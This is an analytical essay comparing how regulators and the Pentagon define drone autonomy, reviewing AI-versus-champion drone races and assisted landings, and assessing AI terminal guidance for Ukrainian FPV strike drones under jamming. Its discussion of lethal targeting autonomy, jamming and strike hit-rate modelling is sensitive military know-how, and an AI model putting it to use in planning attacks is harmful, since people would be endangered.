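The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system by only two functions. Once someone activates it, the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

If a weapon picks targets and fires unless a soldier stops it, the directive still counts it as autonomous and calls it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". It would not be autonomous under the EU's test, because somebody can intervene.

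A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and steer itself to the target at the end, as long as a person decides which to attack. The operator can select a single object or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. A drone sent against one column of vehicles is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone with the same recognition software would be autonomous if sent to attack any tank of a certain model.

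The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Its example of such munitions is a wire-guided one, so it would seem not to cover an attack drone flown by hand through a fibre-optic cable.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, by Noah Tan (2026), identifies a case that the wording leaves open. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the operator selected no longer exists. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are carrying out the operator's selection or making their own.

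Tan also shows that an aircraft can change class without changes to its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still approve each attack. Tan concludes that users run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. This overlap is possible because the directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select targets, and as semi-autonomous if somebody intends it not to.

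These definitions date from January 2023. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so anyone applying the exact wording should check for a newer version.

### Six drones under five definitions

The table applies each definition to six small drones, using the EU's wording for intervention. Every drone that has a link is assumed to have a working one, except the strike drone.

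| Drone | No pilot can intervene | Does its task from its own sensing | Copes with unforeseen events | Chooses how to reach a goal | Selects and engages targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone flown by hand | No | Only for stabilising | No | No | No |
| Mapping drone on GPS waypoints | No | Yes, for flying the route | No | No, a person set the route | Unarmed |
| Camera drone that follows a person and dodges trees | No | Yes, for following | No, only obstacles it can detect | Yes, for its path | Unarmed |
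| Strike drone finishing an attack on a marked target after losing its link | Yes | Yes, for the last stretch | No | Barely, it steers at the mark | No, a person chose the target |
| Delivery drone whose supervisor watches many | No | Yes, for the delivery | Not if it relies on the supervisor | Yes, if it plans its own route | Unarmed |
| Armed drone with no radio that attacks an object of a trained type | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |

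The hand-flown FPV drone is remotely piloted under every definition, apart from its stabilising software. The armed drone with no radio is autonomous under every definition except EASA's, which none of the six drones clearly meets. The four drones in between are the kinds people mostly buy and argue about, and each is autonomous under some definitions but not others.

These tests can't be ranked by strictness. Under the EU's test, the strike drone is autonomous and the camera drone isn't. If the test is choosing how to reach a goal, the camera drone fits better, because it picks a path through a wood while the strike drone heads for a target. The first result would matter to a court asking who could have stopped an accident, and the second to an engineer comparing software.

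EU law has a separate term, "follow-me mode", for part of what the camera drone does. In this mode, the aircraft constantly follows the remote pilot within a set radius. The term describes the aircraft's behaviour, not who is in charge, so a buyer can understand it without defining autonomy.

### How the definitions hold up

A definition is of little use if nobody can check whether a drone meets it. The EU's is the easiest to check, sometimes even from wreckage, which in the V2U's case had no parts for operator control. It is harder to establish from outside whether a drone selects its own targets. A 2021 UN report described forces in Libya using the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection. Tan recounts that some analysts concluded the weapon had been fully autonomous, while the manufacturer disputed this and maintains that a person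 carries out its strikes. Without a connection nobody could intervene, but a person may still have picked the targets beforehand.

ISO's definition can be tested once the task and the conditions are fixed. For example, a buyer can request a hundred deliveries in rain and count how many needed a person's help. To test the goal-based definition, people must first agree on what counts as a goal. Testing EASA's definition requires proof of how the drone would handle events that nobody has imagined.

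The definitions also differ in how clearly they separate perception from decisions. The EU's doesn't separate them, since a pilot who can't intervene is excluded from both. ISO's covers both, because a task "based on current state and sensing" includes the sensing and the machine's response to it. The goal-based definition concerns decisions, but Bondar and Mande's version includes finding and identifying the target. The Pentagon's separates them most clearly, because a weapon whose software recognises, tracks and ranks possible targets is still semi-autonomous if a person chooses among them.

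This is less clear for a drone trained to attack a type of object. A person chooses the type, but the software determines whether a particular object belongs to it. If the drone is set to attack whatever it recognises as that type, a mistake in recognition is also a mistake about whom to attack.

After an accident, an investigator will want to know who could have intervened. The EU's definition is the most useful for this, and the Pentagon's main label is the least useful because it covers both weapons that a soldier can stop and weapons that nobody can. The directive's narrower term for operator-supervised weapons does separate the two. Under the EU's test, a supervisor watching 20 delivery drones can intervene in any one of them, but perhaps not in two that go wrong in the same five seconds. "Able to intervene" would need a time limit to be of much use to an investigator in that case.

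None of the five definitions does well on all three criteria. The EU's test is easy to check and identifies who could step in, but it does not cover what the software does. The Pentagon's definition distinguishes a choice from the perception behind it, but only for weapons.

### Levels of autonomy

Since a yes-or-no label gives such mixed results, many people have tried numbered levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten in 1978, while studying remotely controlled undersea machines. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, and carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone. Going from needing approval to allowing a veto is the same as going from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

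In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory drew up a scale for uncrewed aircraft that runs from 0, remote piloting, to 10, full autonomy. The lower levels cover preplanned missions and responses to faults. Levels 5 and above cover groups of aircraft that coordinate and, at later levels, understand the battlefield around them. A lone drone that picks its own target could therefore rank below a team of unarmed survey drones that divide a field between them.

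ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, came from a working group led by the US standards institute NIST. It scores the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the surroundings, and the machine's independence from people. Scoring the surroundings is an improvement for small drones, because an instruction like "Fly to the other end" is simple to carry out over farmland but very hard inside a collapsed building. But combining the three scores into a single level can give a hard mission in an easy place the same level as an easy mission in a hard one.

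The drone industry took its best-known autonomy scale, levels 0 to 5, from cars. In the version published by Drone Industry Insights, a German market research firm, a pilot does all the flying at level 0. At level 3 the software can handle a whole flight in suitable conditions while the pilot stands ready to take over, and at level 4 it no longer needs the pilot as a backup. At level 5 it also plans the flight. Such a scale suits cars because nearly all of them do the same job, carrying people along roads, whereas drones do many different jobs. A parcel drone and an armed drone that hunts vehicles could share level 4, since the level describes the flying and not its purpose.

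Dario Floreano and Robert Wood devised a scale of autonomy for small drones in a 2015 review in *Nature*. At the lowest level, sensory-motor autonomy, the drone turns a person's commands, such as a height to hold or waypoints to visit, into control signals. Reactive autonomy adds staying on course in wind, avoiding obstacles, and taking off and landing. Cognitive autonomy adds mapping unfamiliar surroundings, recognising objects and people, planning and learning. Each higher level needs more computing power, which is scarce on an aircraft weighing a few hundred grams.

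The mapping drone fits the sensory-motor level, but the camera drone spans two levels, because dodging trees is reactive and recognising the person it follows is cognitive. The cognitive level, Floreano and Wood's highest, covers both perception and decisions, so recognising a cyclist ranks alongside planning when to go home and recharge. The scale is therefore a poor guide to which choices a drone's owner has given up, though it describes well what the drone's computer must be able to do.

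### The case against one number

Shively blames much of the confusion on the habit of calling a whole aircraft automated or autonomous. Navigating, communicating and giving warnings each involve several tasks, which software may do to different extents. An aircraft may fly itself between waypoints while a person handles all its communications. The division of work also changes during a flight, since many remotely piloted aircraft navigate by software en route but have a pilot control take-off and landing.

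A single autonomy score loses information about which tasks the software does. If each of the seven tasks in flying a small drone is rated from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where software does, there are 10⁷, or ten million, possible combinations. A single scale from 1 to 10 reduces these to ten levels. One drone might score 10 for planning its route and 1 for choosing what to attack, because it flies itself to the area and waits for orders. Another might score 1 and 10, because a pilot flies it to the area and software then picks the target. If their other scores match, their averages are identical. Weighting the tasks differently would separate the two drones, but the ranking would then depend on who chose the weights.

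The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board found them little help in designing systems, partly because they focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together.

In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues listed the idea that autonomy has only one dimension as the first of their "seven deadly myths". They distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. This distinction explains why the EU's regulation and EASA's guidance disagree. The regulation is about self-directedness, which a drone can gain by losing its receiver, while the guidance is about self-sufficiency, which takes years of engineering. A drone with much self-directedness and little self-sufficiency is dangerous,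 and a scale that added the two together would rate it higher for being beyond outside control.

Levels are still useful when they apply to one function at a time, as in the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. For example, "software proposes the route and the pilot approves it" is a level in Sheridan and Verplank's sense, and it clearly applies to route planning.

### Naming the function

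Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz applied and extended the same idea to weapons in 2015. They separated three things that people often combine under "autonomy": which function the machine performs, how it relates to the person in charge, and how sophisticated it is. A simple machine can perform a serious function with nobody in charge. The Israeli Harpy, a much larger drone than those discussed here, has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s. Tan thinks it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, decades before modern AI.

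The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". A drone that flies itself across a country is not an autonomous weapon in this sense if a person then selects its target. But the Red Cross includes searching for, identifying and tracking a target in selecting it, whereas the Pentagon allows all of these in a semi-autonomous weapon. Two negotiators could therefore agree that "selection" must stay with people and still disagree about whether software may track targets.

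Where the software runs also matters. Suppose a program on a distant server matches ten targets to ten drones and sends each drone its coordinates. An inspector who took one drone apart would find only a waypoint follower. Bondar and Mande therefore want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that directs a force as well as the munitions it commands. Their proposal would put a great deal of military software in one category, but the reasoning is sound for civil drones too. If a server assigns and reroutes a delivery company's aircraft, a description of the drone alone leaves out most of the decisions.

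Lawyers and buyers can fairly object that they need a definite answer. A permit office has to say yes or no, and a contract needs terms that a court can enforce. If the answer depends on the function, a seller can advertise the functions that sound impressive and leave out the rest. Tan notes that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Spectrum definitions have a similar weakness. Horowitz and Kahn argue that we should ask how autonomous a weapon is, but a treaty banning weapons above some degree of autonomy would still need to define that degree.

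The reply is right that rules need lines, but the line doesn't have to separate autonomous aircraft from all others. The EU separates flights in which a pilot can intervene from flights in which none can, while the Pentagon's line depends on who selects the target. Each line is reasonably sharp because it concerns one thing, and each misleads when someone uses it for another purpose. For example, a customer might read "not autonomous" in the EU's sense and assume that a person does the steering. A fixed list of functions would also make evasion harder, since a seller would have to fill in every row, including the awkward ones.

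For a small drone, the most useful starting point is a more specific version of ISO's definition. Onboard software is autonomous in a named function if it performs that function from its own sensing, without human help, under stated conditions. The description should also include which choices a person has already made, who can still intervene, and until when.

The strike drone from the start of this section is then autonomous in tracking and steering, from the moment the pilot marks a vehicle until impact, in daylight and at ranges its makers have tested. A person chose the target, and nobody can call off the attack once the link fails. The delivery drone is autonomous in flying and avoiding obstacles, up to a stated wind speed, and a supervisor can order it to land within a stated number of seconds. These descriptions take more words than "autonomous", and a manufacturer would have to run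 tests to supply the numbers.

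## Whether software flies better than a skilled pilot

Onboard software now flies about as fast as the best human pilots on a track whose layout its developers know in advance, and its lap times vary less. But it crashes in situations that a good pilot can survive. It is harder to judge how software compares with pilots in unfamiliar places, because the main experiments there only compare programs with each other.

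### Reaction time and safe speed

When the link works, the first argument for software is that it reacts faster. A racing pilot takes about 220 milliseconds to react, and a fast video feed brings the total delay to roughly 250 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 5 metres in that time. Swift, the racing system that Kaufmann and colleagues built, takes about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command, during which a drone at the same speed covers 0.8 metres.

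Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast is Too Fast?*, studied how this delay limits the speed at which a robot can safely cross unknown, cluttered surroundings. The robot in their model never slows down, so it has to dodge, and there is a limit to how hard it can push itself sideways. A simplified version of the problem fits on one line. A drone flying at speed *v* detects a pole at distance *s*. It carries on for the delay *t*, then accelerates sideways at *a* until it has shifted by the distance *d* that it needs to clear the pole. The shift takes √(2*d*/*a*) seconds, and the delay and the shift must both fit into the time before the drone reaches the pole, so

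maximum safe speed = *s* / (*t* + √(2*d*/*a*))

Suppose the drone detects the pole at 10 metres, has to move half a metre, and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. The dodge takes about 320 milliseconds. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, the maximum safe speed is about 18 metres per second, and with 40 milliseconds it is about 28. If the drone can accelerate sideways four times as hard, the two speeds become about 25 and 50. Delay lowers the safe speed most for the most agile aircraft, because their dodges take so little time.

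The distance at which the drone detects the pole matters just as much. Doubling it doubles the safe speed, whatever the delay. In this example, a pilot who spots a thin cable at 20 metres could safely fly at 35 metres a second, faster than software that reacts in 40 milliseconds but doesn't detect the cable until it is 10 metres away.

Later work has made the model more realistic. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time a quadcopter takes to tilt, which it must do before it can move sideways. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) adds the time the software needs to decide to dodge, and allows for moving obstacles. If a bird approaches at 10 metres a second while the drone flies towards it at 20, the gap closes at 30 metres a second and shrinks by 7.5 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds.

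All this concerns surprises. On a known track, pilots can make up for much of their slower reactions by looking ahead.

### Races against champions

Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and won 15 of 25 races. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten defeats, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Swift's software did not account for the other drone, so it flew just as aggressively when it had a comfortable lead, whereas the pilots could slow down when they were ahead to reduce the risk of crashing.

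Swift used only its onboard sensors in the races, but its makers had prepared it with motion-capture recordings from the same track. Motion capture uses fixed cameras to measure a drone's position very precisely. They used the recordings to correct their simulator and then trained the network further in it. It remained unclear whether the software could win somewhere its makers did not control.

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 gave a partial answer. The organisers built the drones, chose the hall and the track, and banned motion capture. A team from Delft University of Technology won, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) describes it as the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which weighed just under a kilogram, had a single camera and reached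 28 metres a second. The Delft network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, so it also handled stabilisation, which Swift had left to an ordinary flight controller.

Delft's drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and neither of its human opponents completed the course. The best human time in the last two rounds was 19.14 seconds. In the final, neither the drone nor the pilot finished, but Delft won the title.

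Those times came from the team's fastest networks, which were also unreliable. The team had no network that could both beat champions and usually finish on that track. The network that flew the quarter-final completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43, but never flew the course in less than 23 seconds, so it would have lost to the quicker humans.

*On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) compared software from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) with professional pilots at two sites. The pilots' drones carried lead-filled copies of the computer and camera so that both sides flew the same weight. In an arena with motion capture, the software averaged 4.65 seconds a lap using only its onboard sensors. Minchan Kim, a world champion, averaged 4.71 seconds, but one of his 196 laps took 15.75 seconds, and without it his average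 would also be 4.65. His best lap was more than half a second faster than the software's.

The software flew 27 laps at the arena without crashing, although motion capture supplied its position in 21 of them. The three pilots crashed 14 times in 323 laps. Twenty-seven laps are too few to show the clear reliability advantage that Bosello and colleagues claim, because someone who crashed at the pilots' average rate would complete 27 laps without a crash about three times in ten.

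At the second site, a hangar without motion capture, Kim was faster, averaging 5.80 seconds to the software's 6.02. The track and lighting had also changed, so the lack of motion capture may not be the only reason Kim was faster. The software's times varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds against Kim's 0.40. The software crashed four times in 45 laps, while Kim crashed twice in 63. Three of the software's crashes were collisions with Kim, who recovered from two of them.

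Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes a best-of-nine final in January 2026, when Kim raced TII's drone again. He often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for a mistake. With the score at four heats each, the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover, and Kim won. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the losing team, said that recovery was the difference between them. She added that unfamiliar lighting can interfere with the drone's camera and that airflow from another drone can disturb its sensors. A result of five heats to four is too close to show which side flies better, but it does rule out the idea that software had clearly surpassed champion pilots by then.

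The strongest claim for software comes from Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) in Zurich, in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. To reduce collisions with other drones, which had set back Swift and Delft's drone, they trained a network in simulation against a varied pool of opponents, including reckless ones. They then raced it against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. In five one-against-one races, the software completed every lap, while Schaepper completed an average of 53% of the course before crashing. When he raced against three software-flown drones at once, the completion figures were 92% for the software and 58% for Schaepper.

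Schaepper had completed all ten of his solo runs, so the opponents made a difference. Geles and colleagues conclude that pilots take more risks when they fall behind, and Schaepper agreed. The start probably contributed too, because the software began each race from a hover and Schaepper from a stand. In solo runs, the software's best three-lap time and best first lap were each about a second faster than his. Once both were at speed, the software's best single lap was 5.10 seconds and Schaepper's was 5.19.

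The two sides also had very different information. Schaepper flew using the view from his nose camera, while forty-two motion-capture cameras gave the software the position and speed of every drone on the track. A desktop computer did the calculations. Kaufmann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the new study, had called it unfair to compare people with software that relies on motion capture. The objection applies equally to *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), in which a network beat three champions in time trials. The Zurich races do show that a network can learn to share a track if it is given the position of every drone.

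### What each side had before the start

| Contest | Software | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Swift against three champions | Track map, training in simulation, motion-capture recordings from the same track | A week's practice |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Track map, known gate size and shape, training in simulation | A separate contest between humans in the same hall, on the same dates |
| TII arena | Exact gate positions, pictures of the gates, a fastest route worked out in advance | Three days for Kim and five for the other two, including timed laps |
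| TII hangar | Surveyed gate positions, pictures of the hangar, a fastest route worked out in advance | Two days, including races |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | A year of preparation by the team | A course that Kim knew by heart |
| Zurich, 2026 | Training in simulation, live positions of all drones | Two hours' practice on a track Schaepper already knew |

The pilots also knew the tracks, so having a map did not in itself give the software an unfair advantage. The pilots and the software differ in how they perform when the map is wrong or missing. Delft's software located itself by finding the corners of square gates and comparing them with their known positions. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to a gate of another shape without training, whereas their software would need a new way of recognising it.

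Preparing software for a new track is getting easier, though. TII's team took its drone to two more venues, one of them outdoors at the Abu Dhabi Grand Prix. It needed 80 extra training pictures, new camera settings and a new route. At the Grand Prix, the drone beat a professional who had averaged 6.51 seconds a lap in the arena, much slower than Kim. Most working pilots are surely closer to that professional than to Kim, and many are much slower than either.

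### Software that helps a pilot land

All professional drone pilots need to land, though few need to beat a champion. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) asked 28 people to land a real drone on one of several small platforms while watching it directly from 11 metres, where it was hard to judge how far away the drone was. The group's later study, *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), used the same distance because it was enough to separate experts from novices.

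The assistant did not know how many platforms there were, where they stood or which one the pilot wanted. It had two downward-facing cameras that measured depth, and it had to infer the pilot's goal from the way they were flying. The pilot and the assistant each produced a desired velocity, and the drone followed the average:

velocity flown = ½ (pilot's velocity + assistant's velocity)

If the pilot steers right at 1 metre a second and the assistant steers left at the same speed, the drone stays where it is. A determined pilot can therefore counteract the assistant, but the assistant's small corrections still take effect when the pilot hesitates.

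Backman and colleagues trained the assistant entirely in simulation, using artificial pilots who differed in skill, speed, aggressiveness and willingness to follow its suggestions. When real people used it, their share of successful landings rose from 51.4% to 98.2%. With the assistant, participants at every level of experience did better than the most experienced participants did without it.

This effect is larger than any in the races, and the assistant helped experts as well as beginners. But much of the benefit may come from the cameras. The assistant could measure the drone's position over the platform, while a pilot standing 11 metres away had to guess. Showing the pilot a picture from the same cameras might have closed part of the gap without any software controlling the drone. The experiment therefore does not show that the assistant controls a drone better than an expert with an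 equally good view.

The 2022 result does show that software can make up for missing skill without taking over the whole job. The person chose the platform, and the software helped the drone get there. Backman and colleagues left that choice to the person because a fully automatic drone cannot change its objective in response to events that its sensors miss or its designers never considered. An earlier version of the experiment, *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020), ran in a web browser with a simulated drone and keyboard controls, so the 2022 result also matters because it moved the idea to a physical aircraft.

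### From the track to ordinary work

Software can fly through places that nobody has mapped for it. The system in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* learned in simulation and then flew through real forests, derailed trains and collapsed buildings that were not part of its training. It turned camera images directly into a short path ahead, which saved processing time. The researchers also tested how delay and poor distance measurements affected it by flying a drone towards a single pole ten times at each speed. They compared several navigation programs, so the results are good evidence of which program avoids obstacles best, but they don't show how a good FPV pilot would have done.

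In much paid work, a pilot can compensate for slow reactions by flying slowly. A drone inspecting a roof at 2 metres a second covers only half a metre during a reaction time of 250 milliseconds. A racing pilot can't slow down in this way, so races exaggerate the value of quick reactions for work that can be done slowly.

Crashes also matter less in races. Completing 38 flights out of 43 is good for an experimental racing drone, and the Delft team attributes most of the failures to development work or hardware. A roofing firm that flew ten jobs a day at that rate would average more than one crash a day. Slower flight should be much safer, but the firm can't work out how much safer from lap times.

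Racing does show that a computer light enough for a small drone can handle the seeing and steering at speeds few people can manage. Bahnam and colleagues point out that autonomous drones usually fly too slowly to make the best use of their batteries, so faster control could extend their range. The even lap times are also promising for mapping and delivery companies, which want consistent flights.

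Gates marked the route in every race, and no competitor had to deal with a cable missing from the map or a resident stepping out onto the roof. The races therefore tested flying but left out most of the decisions. GovAI's finding that AI still falls short of human drone operators concerns those decisions, so software could win every race without contradicting it.

A firm deciding between a pilot and software would learn more from a trial closer to the landing experiment. The firm could test a beginner, an experienced pilot, the software alone, and a beginner with the software's help on the same unfamiliar roofs, all with the same camera view, and count the collisions and the photographs that had to be retaken.

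## What autonomy adds when the link to the pilot fails

In the races and the landing trials, the pilots could always see where the drone was and steer it. When the link fails, even a skilled pilot can do neither. *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (Hunder, Reuters, 2024) reports that an FPV drone without guidance software then falls to the ground or carries straight on. Even mediocre software does better than that, but how much it adds depends on how often the link fails at a point in the flight where the software can take over.

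On armed drones, the software that takes over when the link fails is terminal guidance, which can only steer towards an object that a person has already marked. The pilot needs a working link for take-off, the flight to the area and the search, which all come before the marking. RBC-Ukraine reports that one Ukrainian system takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. That is 4 to 5% of a 10-kilometre flight.

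### Where the 80% figure comes from

The largest estimate of this benefit comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her evidence is that "multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies" agreed on the figures, and she cites no trial or count of flights.

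People in Ukraine had been hearing a similar number for months. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, predicted to Hunder that AI-operated FPV drones could hit their targets about 80% of the time. He said most units were then hitting 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. Reuters repeated the prediction that November, in an article that The Christian Science Monitor carried. Nothing shows that Bondar's interviewees got their figure from Makarchuk. But soldiers and manufacturers who have heard a number for months may well agree with it when asked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than even a short log of flights.

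The starting point of 10–20% is also low for a good crew. Operators at the front told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. A rise to 70–80% would roughly double the success rate of these skilled operators. Bondar's summary that strikes become three to four times as likely to succeed fits only the top of her starting range, since a rise to 70% is a factor of 3.5 from 20% but a factor of seven from 10%.

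A drone team's hit rate also depends on what it counts as success. Bondar explains that crews expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. Jajcay, who kept statistics for his FPV team, more strictly counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, struck it and exploded. By that standard, his team's radio-controlled drones hit on 43% of sorties over six months. On about another 10%, the drone struck the target but the warhead failed, so counting those strikes would raise the rate to about 53%. If he included the missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference, the rate fell to between 20% and 30%.

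### What crews found

"Michael", the commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, was less impressed by guidance than Bondar's interviewees. His unit had tested it in the field a couple of times, with "quite inconclusive" results, he told David Hambling, whose report is summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*. The software could lock on only to a target that stood out clearly from its background, and locking on was especially hard in summer. Michael thought guidance could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

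Michael also said that a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could reach an 80% hit rate without the software. The same report says that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, so his figure presumably covers only flights on which the link held.

Through interviews published in 2025 by the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko found that guided drones did very well on the training ground but had mixed results in battle. Brave1 told them that the army was already buying guided drones and using them at the front. It also listed the drones' faults, including that operators could not aim at a chosen point on a vehicle.

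The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that both had turned to fibre-optic drones instead. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the manufacturer whom ISW quotes calling the technology "raw" is evidently the one who spoke to Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko. ISW also cites the head of another Ukrainian drone company, who said in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone from launch.

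CSIS describes two kinds of jamming. Portable jammers cover 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, while powerful long-range jammers disrupt links over much larger areas. A pilot can mark a target before the drone enters a portable jammer's range, and the software can then finish the attack. If long-range jamming cuts the link earlier in the flight, the pilot never sees the target and so cannot mark it.

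The only count of combat results for guided FPV drones covers 20 flights by one brigade. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that a system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law hit on all ten of its trial launches. The brigade then bought 100 units and reported success in about half of its first 20 combat uses. Ten hits in 20 could come from a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%, a range that includes both the hit rate of an ordinary skilled crew and the lower end of Bondar's estimate. The drop from trials to combat is more informative. A system that hit half the time would hit ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so the trials must have been much easier than combat.

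### A model of one flight

Simple arithmetic shows how such different reports can all be honest. Let *L* be the share of flights on which the link holds to the end, and *A* the share on which it fails after the pilot has marked a target. On the remaining flights it fails before that. Let *p* be the pilot's chance of hitting over a working link, and *s* the software's chance of hitting once a target is marked. If the pilot keeps control for as long as the link works, then

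success without guidance = *L* × *p*

success with guidance = *L* × *p* + *A* × *s*

Suppose the link works throughout 40% of flights, fails after the pilot has marked the target on 30%, and fails before then on the other 30%. The pilot hits 70% of the time over a working link, and the software hits 80% of the time when the link fails after marking. Without the software, 28% of flights succeed (0.4 × 0.7). The software adds 24 percentage points (0.3 × 0.8), for a total of 52%.

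These inputs are invented, but the pilot's 70% is realistic. Enemy jamming ended 31% of Jajcay's sorties, unannounced jamming by his own side ended about 3%, and interference from other drones ended at least 3%. The team hit its target in 43% of all sorties, which is about 68% of the roughly 63% that were not ended by jamming or interference.

Moving the failures to a different part of the flight changes the value of the software completely:

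| When the link fails | After marking | Before marking | Pilot alone | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some failures early, some late | 30% | 30% | 28% | 52% |
| All failures early | 0% | 60% | 28% | 28% |
| All failures late | 60% | 0% | 28% | 76% |

Two crews using identical software can disagree about whether guidance helps. A crew facing long-range jamming is close to the middle row and will say that guidance is useless against jammers, while a crew that loses contact behind the last hill is close to the bottom row and will say that it nearly triples their hits. A developer who counts hits per marked target will report 80% in all three cases, because that count leaves out flights that failed before a target was marked.

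The gain from autonomy also depends on the pilot's skill. A novice who hits 35% of the time over a working link succeeds on 14% of flights in the mixed case. If the novice hands every marked target to the software, even when the link still works, the rate rises to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. This is four times the original rate, consistent with Bondar's summary. An expert who did the same would only double their rate, from 28% to 56%.

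Bondar's final rate of 70–80% is harder to explain than her multiple. If the software hits 80% of marked targets, pilots must reach and mark a target on 94% of flights to achieve an overall rate of 75%. Jajcay's team would have reached about 73% at best, and only if all those link failures had come after the target was marked. Bondar's figure is believable as a rate per marked target, or for places where nearly all the jamming is close to the target, but it looks too high as an average for the whole front in early 2025.

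The model assumes that a lost link never returns, but according to CSIS, one widely used Ukrainian system can hold a drone's height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. That would save some flights whose link failed early. The model also assumes that the software has the same chance of success from any distance, though a target marked from far away looks smaller in the picture and has more time to move. Finally, it assumes that the pilot marked the right target.

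### Wide use by 2026, with few measurements

Guidance spread quickly after those early reports. In July, DroneXL (2026) reported that it had become standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, with a person still picking every target. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that it came into large-scale use on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing, medium-range drones in 2026. He argues that guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

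Other accounts from the same period are more modest. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, reported that Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and fitted some of them to thousands of drones, at a time when it was making several million drones a year. Industry figures told them that the software often still needed improvement. Earlier in 2025, according to Breaking Defense, Bondar had estimated that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%. Thousands of drones per system, even across dozens of systems, could fall well short of half. "Standard" may mean only that most crews could get guided drones, even if most drones had no guidance.

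Individual attacks show that guidance can succeed where a pilot can't. Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, told Pavlov and Hunder about a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit it without guidance. The AI Incident Database reproduces a newspaper account of a drone called the Bumblebee, which lost contact with its crew as it descended on a building that Russian soldiers were using. It still hit an outside wall, after drones with human pilots had missed. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed the soldiers. But people retell attacks like these because they worked, so they are weak evidence of how often guidance fails.

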